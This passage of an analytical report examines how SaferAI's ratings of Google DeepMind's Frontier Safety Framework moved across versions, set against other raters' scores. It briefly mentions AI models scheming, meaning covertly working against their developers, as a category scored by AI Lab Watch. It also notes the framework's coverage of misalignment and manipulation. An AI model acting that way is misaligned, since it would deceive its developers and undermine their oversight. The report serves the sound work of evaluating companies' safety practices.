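Version 3.1 includes a change log, which partly meets SaferAI's request. In it, Google DeepMind lists six changes, including the TCLs, the higher security level and a description of its internal governance, but gives almost no reasons for them. The GovAI review finds the governance description thin because it doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The three councils are still missing from version 3.1.

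The log also omits some edits to the commitments. In version 3.0, the company prefaced its conditions for accepting a model's risk with "if, for example". It has now removed "for example", which makes the list more binding. It now promises to review the framework at least once a year, where it previously promised to update it. It has also added that it may wait until a model reaches a threshold before deciding on specific mitigations, a kind of deferral that Stelling and colleagues criticise across the industry. In the passage on safety cases, it has dropped "if deemed necessary" but kept "may be updated".

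## How Google DeepMind's rating moved

SaferAI gave Google DeepMind a rating of 20% in July 2025, when version 2.0 of the framework was in force. It gave the same rating for version 3.0, which Stelling and colleagues criticise for weakening several commitments. The only clear fall in the rating came between October 2024 and July 2025.

| SaferAI rating | FSF version in force | Google DeepMind | Anthropic (highest score) |
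|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 1.0 | "Weak", about 28% by inference | 2.2 out of 5 (44%) |
| July 2025 | 2.0 | 20% | 35% |
| 2025 paper | 3.0 | 20% | 34% |

The 28% is an estimate, because Chow reported only the label "weak" for Google DeepMind in 2024. Semafor later wrote that the company had twice Meta's score in that round, and TIME's article on the July 2025 ratings put Meta's old score at 14%. If "twice" is rounded, the estimate could be off by a few points. Google DeepMind's score certainly fell, since TIME reported that it and Anthropic both scored lower than in 2024. In July 2025, Google DeepMind ranked fourth, behind Anthropic, OpenAI (33%) and Meta (22%).

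### The fall before version 3.0

This fall could have come from SaferAI's change of method, version 2.0 itself, or both. Version 3.0 can't explain it, because Google DeepMind published that version two months after the July ratings. SaferAI told TIME that its method had become more detailed and that this accounted for some of the differences in scores. SaferAI had also stopped counting anything outside the frameworks.

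The other companies' scores fit that explanation fairly well. xAI rose from 0% to 18% and Meta from 14% to 22%. Campos said in 2024 that xAI had published barely anything about risk management, so it had little to lose when SaferAI stopped counting other publications and a lot to gain from writing a framework. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had more to lose. But OpenAI also publishes reports on its models, and it overtook Google DeepMind, so the new method is unlikely to be the full explanation.

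TIME attributes the change in Anthropic's rating to the company's removal of commitments on insider threats from its policy days before it released its Claude 4 models, a move Campos called "very bad process". The nearest equivalent for Google DeepMind is the caveat about industry-wide adoption, which Stelling and colleagues list among the changes since version 1.0 that lowered its scores. It is unclear how many of the roughly eight points came from the caveat and how many from the method.

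### The same total with a different profile

SaferAI's marks from mid-2025 are public because the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, used them as evidence for its own ratings. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) gives the marks for treatment and governance, and its score sheets *Risk Identification* (2025) and *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) give the rest. The table compares these marks with the scores for version 3.0. Its last column shows the score a company would get if it matched the best mark among the twelve companies on every criterion.

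| Dimension | Mid-2025 marks (version 2.0) | Version 3.0 | Median of twelve companies | Best marks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 17% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 31% | 21% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 23% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 16% | 11% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 21.75% (published: 20%) | 20.25% (published: 20%) | 18% | 51% |

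The mid-2025 marks don't quite match the rating SaferAI published that July. Google DeepMind's four dimensions average 21.75% instead of 20%, and Meta's average 25.75% instead of 22%. The institute finished gathering evidence on 24 June, so it may have printed an earlier round of scoring. That alone could explain small differences between the first two columns.

Stricter marking, rather than version 3.0 itself, probably explains much of the ten-point fall in risk analysis. A company that matched the highest mark any company received on each criterion would now score 28% in this dimension, less than Google DeepMind alone scored in mid-2025. If SaferAI's standard had stayed the same, the best parts of several companies' frameworks would all have had to get worse within months.

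Scores on criterion 2.2.1.1, qualitative capability thresholds, roughly indicate how much of the fall was specific to Google DeepMind. In mid-2025, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each had 90%. In the paper, Google DeepMind has 25% and the other two have 50%. If stricter marking lowered all three scores by 40 points, the vaguer CCLs and lack of tiers lowered Google DeepMind's by another 25, which is about half a point of its overall rating. This assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI had not weakened their own thresholds in the meantime.

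Version 3.0 is a more likely cause of the fall on criterion 2.2.3, which covers whether risk modelling supports a company's thresholds. Google DeepMind scored 90% in mid-2025, the highest of the five companies on the sheet, but 50% in the paper. There, SaferAI objects to the marginal-risk provision that Version 3.0 introduced. The fall lowers Google DeepMind's overall rating by 1.3 points.

Google DeepMind gained most in risk identification. Its mark for covering known risks rose from 18% to 43%, which by itself adds 2.5 points to the overall rating. The new manipulation threshold is the obvious reason, but OpenAI's mark also rose, from 30% to 63%, so SaferAI may have marked more generously here. The rise should have lifted Google DeepMind's risk identification score by ten points, but that score rose by only five. Google DeepMind already had zero for finding unknown risks, so if the weights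 stayed the same, it must have lost the other five points on risk modelling.

Governance is its weakest dimension, nine points below the median. In mid-2025, SaferAI gave the company zero for each of the following:

- a named owner for every key risk
- a risk committee at management level
- procedures for escalating incidents
- an executive risk officer
- a central risk function
- an internal audit function involved in AI governance
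- a board committee that oversees risk decisions

Other companies share some of these gaps. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic documents anything like an executive risk officer and that seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit. They consider such roles important because people in these roles help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety in other dangerous industries.

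Google DeepMind's only high governance mark in mid-2025 was 90% for having a committee that advises management on risk (criterion 4.2.2). SaferAI lowered this mark after version 3.0 dropped the names of the company's councils. Even a fall to zero would have lowered the governance score by only three points, but the score fell by five, so SaferAI probably lowered other governance marks too. One may be the 50% for oversight by bodies outside the board, since version 3.0 also dropped the AGI Safety Council's periodic review.

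Version 3.0's strongest marks include 75% for security thresholds. Like every other company's framework, it scored zero for a fully numerical risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues criticize companies generally for defining their tolerances with words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without attaching measurable conditions to them.

The paper reports two of Google DeepMind's scores inconsistently. Governance is 11% in one table and 12% elsewhere. Criterion 3.2.2.1, on monitoring whether mitigations still work, is 75% in the main text and 50% in the appendix. Depending on which figures are right, the four dimensions average between 19.75% and 21%, so the headline score is accurate to within a point. The second discrepancy matters more for the argument about version 3.0, because Stelling and colleagues say the revision lowered the mark on this criterion. That mark was already 50% in mid-2025,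 so the published figures show either no change or a rise.

### Why weaker clauses barely move the total

The five changes that Stelling and colleagues list count against four criteria, each a small part of the total rating. Criterion 3.2.2.1 makes up 2% of the rating (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25), because it is 40% of a group that makes up 40% of the monitoring half of risk treatment, and risk treatment is a quarter of the rating. Criterion 4.2.2 makes up about 0.8%, because it is one of six equal criteria in a group that makes up a fifth of governance.

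The next table shows how many points Google DeepMind's overall rating would fall if SaferAI lowered each mid-2025 mark by one step of its scale or to zero.

| Criterion | Share of rating | Mid-2025 mark | One step lower | Lowered to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2.2.1 Monitoring of mitigations | 2.0% | 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2.2.1.1 Qualitative capability thresholds | 2.2% | 90% | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.1.1.1 Qualitative risk tolerance | 2.3% | 10% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
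| 4.2.2 Advisory committee | 0.8% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| All four | 7.4% | | 1.2 | 4.0 |

A one-step drop on all four criteria would have taken 1.2 points from Google DeepMind, about half of what it gained on known risks. So a company can loosen its monitoring, thresholds and governance in a single revision, add one new risk domain, and still receive a slightly higher rating.

Another reason the total hardly moves is that Google DeepMind started with only 10% on risk tolerance. Two of the five changes count against this criterion, but together they could lower the total by no more than a quarter of a point.

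Any average of 65 criteria will respond weakly to changes in a few of them, so this is not a mistake in SaferAI's method. But the overall rating can't show whether a revision weakened a framework, so a reader who wants to know that needs to look at the individual criteria.

SaferAI does not appear to have rated version 3.1, and its improvements would probably change the total just as little. If the new tiers raised the score on criterion 2.2.1.1 by one step, from 25% to 50%, the total would rise by about half a point. The examples of measures for Security Level 2+ could raise the score on the criterion for precisely defined security measures, where Google DeepMind scored zero in mid-2025. A score of 25% there would add about 0.7 points.

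### Campos's explanation and the company's reply

Campos told TIME that some of Google's safety research was good, and he attributed its low score to a lack of firm commitments in its policies. The mid-2025 marks support his explanation, particularly on pausing. Criterion 2.2.4 covers whether a company has a policy of pausing development if the required safeguards are not ready. Meta scored 90% on it and Google DeepMind scored 10%, having written only that a response plan "may involve" a pause. The criterion makes up 3.25% of the rating, so this difference accounted for 2.6 points, more than the two points that separated the companies in the published ranking. Meta also scored much higher on risk modelling, at 69% to Google DeepMind's 25%. Google DeepMind was ahead on treatment and, by one point, on governance.

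Campos also criticised the company for releasing Gemini 2.5, a frontier model, without sharing safety information, which he called an "egregious failure". The release could not have directly lowered the score under SaferAI's 2025 method, which assesses what a framework commits a company to, because the framework was the same before and after the release. Readers could easily conclude otherwise, because TIME placed the remark directly after his explanation of the score. The lapse could have counted under the broader 2024 method. Under the current method, it is evidence for a limitation that SaferAI admits, that a company's practice can differ from its policy.

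A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that AI safety involves a wide range of possible mitigations and that the company's approach "extends well beyond what's captured" by the reports. The spokesperson also objected that the reports did not include all industry benchmarks. The objection is accurate about SaferAI's rating, but it doesn't address Campos's complaint that the company promises too little. He had already granted that the research was good.

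The reply was also a response to the Future of Life Institute's index, which came out on the same day and covers much more than frameworks. Its reviewers considered research, benchmark results and a survey that let companies submit information. With this broader evidence, Google DeepMind got a C−, which put it well ahead of Meta's D but still behind Anthropic's C+ and OpenAI's C.

### Why other raters place it above Meta

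AI Lab Watch (2025), another project that scores AI companies on safety, gave Google DeepMind 21% in July 2025, almost the same as SaferAI's figure, and Meta 5%, which was very different from SaferAI's. Its scores are based on what companies do, with 27% of the score for assessing models' risks, 21% for preventing scheming (a model covertly working against its developers) and 14% for boosting safety research.

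Google DeepMind did best on research, with 56%, which accounts for nearly 8 of its 21 points. Without that category, and with the other weights scaled up to compensate, it would still score above Meta, at about 15% compared with less than 1%. The largest remaining difference is in risk assessment, where Google DeepMind had 29% and Meta 1%. The rating largely fails to capture this difference, because SaferAI gives companies credit for promising to test their models but nothing extra for testing them.

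The Future of Life Institute has placed Google DeepMind above Meta in four successive editions of its index. Its *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) gave Google DeepMind a D+ and Meta an F. In July 2025 they got a C− and a D, and that December the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave them a C and a D. In July 2026, Google DeepMind got a C again and Meta came fourth, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

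The July 2025 edition is the most useful for explaining the disagreement, because its reviewers had SaferAI's marks when they graded safety frameworks. They gave Google DeepMind and Meta the same grade in that category, a D+. Google DeepMind's lead came from other categories, above all information sharing, where it got a B and Meta a D. It also did better on risk assessment and on current harms, which includes tests of how models behave. In that round, the institute and SaferAI largely agreed about the two companies' frameworks but differed in how much else they counted.

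By December 2025, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute no longer agreed about the frameworks. The institute graded Google DeepMind's framework C+ and Meta's D+. Google DeepMind's grade had risen by a full letter since the summer, and version 3.0 had come out in between, but SaferAI's total had not changed. The two organisations ask different questions. In the summer edition, the institute's reviewers graded how confident they were that a framework would prevent catastrophic risks, with a D meaning low confidence and a C moderate. A reviewer could reasonably feel more confident about a framework that covers manipulation and requires a safety case for some internal uses, and give less weight to a change from "will" to "may". Different reviewers or evidence could also explain part of the rise.

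The two raters still have similar complaints about governance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists the updated framework's coverage of manipulation and misalignment among Google DeepMind's strengths, but recommends that the company establish clear decision authority, appoint a risk officer and accept independent audits. In mid-2025, SaferAI gave Google DeepMind zero for a risk officer and 10% for external auditors.
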